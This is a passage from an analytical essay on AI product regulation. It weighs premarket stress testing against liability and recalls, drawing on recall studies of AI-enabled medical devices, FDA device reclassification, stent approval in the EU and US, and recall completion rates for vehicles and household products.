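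Comparing AI-enabled devices with one another avoids some of these problems. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 such devices to recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), in 182 recall events. Of those events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues say is about twice the usual share for 510(k) devices. That percentage counts events, and one device could account for many of them. About 3.4% of all the devices had a recall in their first year.

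Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.7. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from private companies. Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events, or nearly ten times as many per device as private companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push companies to launch too early. But public companies may also sell more units, so more users could notice a fault. The analysis adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance, but not for how widely hospitals used each device.

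A follow-up study found weaker evidence that recalls are linked to validation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43 by the end of August 2024. The raw recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for many other factors, devices with missing information about such studies had a recall rate 1.39 times as high, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect. They still call this one of the most significant factors, because they counted any factor with at least an 80% probability of raising the risk. The clearest factor was whether the software was part of a physical device, which multiplied the rate by 4.45. However, they also adjusted for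 problems that users and manufacturers had reported. If poor validation causes such problems, this adjustment would hide part of its effect.

Neither study provides much information about stress testing. A clinical study can show that software reads good scans correctly without testing it on a corrupted scan or with the hospital's database disconnected. Some studies are also poorly documented. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covers the same 43 recalled devices. Thirteen of them had a reported clinical study, and only four of those 13 came with details of the study's design.

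### What happened when premarket review ended

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025), a working paper, comes closest to comparing the two tools directly. For device types that the FDA moved to a less strict class, Rogers compared safety records before and after the move with those of similar types that had not moved.

When the FDA moved products such as ventilator tubing and hospital beds from the moderate-risk class to the low-risk class, manufacturers no longer needed clearance for new models. They also lost a legal defence, because in the 1990s clearance often protected them from lawsuits. Rogers estimates that reported hospitalisations fell to 61 to 71% below the level otherwise expected. Deaths may have fallen by 40 to 70%, but that estimate is uncertain because there had been only about one death every five years for each type of device.

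Two further results suggest that liability was responsible. The improvement was greatest at large companies, which had the most to lose. When the FDA relaxed the rules for another group of devices in 2015, there was no detectable improvement. Those manufacturers could already be sued, so the change did not increase the threat. Among small manufacturers, the share of lawsuits that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply after deregulation, much as the example of the company with $1 billion to lose would suggest.

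The results are less reassuring for products that the FDA moved from the high-risk to the moderate-risk class, such as soft contact lenses. Manufacturers of these products kept most of their legal protection. Serious events overall showed no clear change, but Rogers's preferred comparison suggests that hospitalisations rose substantially.

The age of the technology also mattered. Rogers estimates that after the FDA moved a device type from high to moderate risk, the share of reported events that were serious tended to rise if the type had existed for less than about 30 years and to fall if it was older. For moves from moderate to low risk, the dividing line was about 63 years. Both ages are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to scattered results. The FDA relaxed the rules only for device types it already considered relatively safe. Ventilator tubing is a mature product with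 well-known ways of failing, so it is a poor guide to frontier AI models.

Europe used to approve high-risk devices on much less evidence than the FDA required. Healthcare in Europe's *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* reports on a study of new heart, bone and nerve devices, 206 of which were approved in both markets. Those approved first in the EU had safety alerts and recalls at nearly three times the rate of the others. Manufacturers decided where to apply first, so they may have taken the riskier devices to Europe first.

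Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, estimated the value of the extra American testing of cardiac stents, the small tubes that hold blocked arteries open. In an article for LSE Business Review, they report that published trials had an average of 1,313 patients for FDA-approved stents and 280 for stents sold only in the EU. Recruiting the additional patients took about nine months. American doctors had 11 stents to choose from, while European doctors had 39 and got the models sold in both markets almost a year earlier.

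Grennan and Town estimate that the American rules for stents are close to the best balance between risk and delay. In the EU, more testing before approval would have increased total benefit by 3 to 7%. With no testing at all, the market would have shrunk considerably, because doctors are reluctant to adopt stents of unknown quality. Grennan and Town also find that monitoring after sale could add to the benefit, but they warn against applying their results to other products without care.

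Nobody appears to have compared similar products with and without compulsory fault tests under the same liability rules. For a long time, there was also little evidence directly comparing American and European recalls. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?*, a 2012 systematic review, found only one report that did so. A consulting firm wrote that report with funding from AdvaMed, the American device makers' trade association, and it was not peer reviewed.

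### How many recalled products get repaired?

A recall removes a danger only from the products that owners bring in or send back. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2020) gives a completion rate of 67% for American vehicle recalls between 2010 and 2014. For recalls between 2014 and 2018, NHTSA reports that manufacturers had repaired 60% of the vehicles by the fifth quarter of the recall. The two figures measure slightly different things, so they don't show that completion rates fell.

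Recall repairs are completed less often on older vehicles. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a manufacturers' association, the average completion rate is 83% for newer vehicles but 44% for vehicles five to ten years old. NHTSA (2025) describes a statistical model the agency uses to find high-risk recalls with low completion rates, so that it can work with manufacturers to raise those rates.

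Recalls work much less well for household products, because manufacturers rarely know who bought them. At a 2017 workshop, staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission put the overall correction rate at about 65%, but that included unsold stock in warehouses and shops. Of the products already in people's homes, about 6% were corrected. Suppose a company has sold 100,000 heaters with cut-outs that don't work, and each year the thermostat sticks in one heater per thousand. About 100 heaters will overheat every year with nothing to stop them. A recall that corrects 6% of the heaters would reduce this to about 94, while a single test on the production line could have reduced it to zero.

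Software can be much easier to correct, as Waymo's fleet-wide updates show. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can withdraw it from every customer at once, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Corrections can still be slow. Of the 182 recall events for AI-enabled devices that Lee and colleagues studied, 108 were unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

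### The case for enforcement

A test plan covers only the conditions that somebody thought of, but customers encounter others too. A recall can address a fault whether or not anyone predicted it. Several of Waymo's recalls concerned situations that the company's own testing had missed.

Harm from unforeseeable failures may go uncompensated, even though these are the failures that enforcement is supposed to catch. In negligence cases, a company is usually responsible only for harm that it could reasonably have foreseen. Product liability is stricter, but EU law generally excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Enforcement also can't begin until somebody notices the failure, which can take years if the harm looks like ordinary illness or bad luck.

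Enforcement after harm also spares harmless products the cost and delay of review before release. Rogers cites a survey of about 200 mostly young companies, in which the 510(k) route cost an average of $24 million and the delay was ten months. After the FDA moved devices out of the high-risk class, patent filings and device submissions rose by at least 140%, with the largest gains at small companies. Overregulation harms patients when it prevents the development of devices that would have helped them, and accident reports don't record this harm.

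*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) proposes making liability the main way to regulate AI. Liability would be divided between a model's developer and the business that deploys it, depending on where the harm originates. This would give each a reason to test for the faults it can control. For example, a bank using a general-purpose model could test what happens when the bank's own database fails, while the model's developer may know nothing about that database.

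The objection about delay is strongest for clinical trials that last months or years, and much weaker for short fault tests. Disabling a thermostat takes minutes, and a developer can give an agent a false tool result without recruiting patients. A legislator could therefore require short, simple tests of known malfunctions without requiring the equivalent of a stent trial for every product.

### The case for testing first

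Compensation can cover damaged property, but it can only partly make up for a death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, an economic analysis, finds that negligence liability alone is inefficient in such cases and that combining it with regulation may be best. Some systems are also hard to control after release. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, who argues that this makes it difficult to limit the harm from an existing AI system but no harder to regulate its development beforehand.

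Testing before release is useful only if the test includes the right condition. Boeing assessed MCAS before release but left out the alarms. An inadequate test can also weaken enforcement later. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval of a medical device blocks many claims under state law. A patient may be unable to sue over a fault because the device passed a review that overlooked it. Legislators can avoid this by making the test a minimum requirement and stating that passing it is no defence in court.

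Testing also produces records that investigators, courts and insurers need. Without these records, a victim may be unable to show what a company knew, and an insurer can't tell a careful company from a careless one. According to the 2012 review, researchers studying British device alerts from 2006 to 2010 asked manufacturers for information about 192 withdrawn or recalled devices, including the clinical data behind each approval and details of the safety issue. Only four manufacturers provided the requested information.

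Enforcement after harm can discourage testing if testing is voluntary. A company's lawyers may advise it not to look for a fault, because a report of the fault could later prove that the company knew about it. If the law requires the company to run the test and keep the results, it can't use this reason to avoid testing, but a company that designs its own test can still choose one it expects to pass.

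### Which failures suit which tool?

The balance between enforcement after harm and stress testing before release depends on the kind of failure. None of the studies above sorted failures by kind, so the following comparison rests more on reasoning than on measurements.

| Kind of failure | Testing before release | Enforcement after harm |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable: a thermostat sticks | Can create the fault directly, often cheaply | Deters a company that could pay, but somebody may get hurt first |
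| Unforeseen: hundreds of cars wait for the same remote staff | Finds it only through a broad search or luck | Can respond once somebody recognises the pattern |
| Reversible: an agent books the wrong flight | May cost more than the harm it prevents | A refund can put most of it right |
| Irreversible: a patient dies | Can act in time | Can deter the next case but cannot undo this one |
| Visible: a car hits a barrier | Useful, but less essential | Works well, since the victim knows whom to sue |
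| Hidden: a cut-out is dead | Works well if the tester makes the cut-out act | Has nothing to act on until a second fault occurs |
| One unit: a single badly soldered joint | A test of the design misses it, so each unit needs its own check | Compensation is usually affordable |
| All units at once: a faulty software release | One test can cover every copy, if the fault appears in a single copy | The damage may exceed what the company owns |

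Real failures combine several of these features. A wrongly booked flight is foreseeable, visible, reversible and limited to one customer, so a compulsory test may not be worth its cost. A software fault that disables the emergency stop on a factory chain's robots is foreseeable, hidden and shared by every unit, and it can kill. The case for testing before release is very strong for such a fault, and enforcement is useful mainly for punishing a company that skipped the test.

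Stress testing and enforcement after harm both work poorly against an unforeseen failure that stays hidden and then causes irreversible harm everywhere at once, because testers don't know what to look for and courts act too late to prevent the harm. A company can still limit the damage by releasing a product to a few users first, keeping a working off switch and monitoring for near misses. A gradual release gives some failures time to appear while few people are exposed, but by the rule of three, 1,000 uneventful trials can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.
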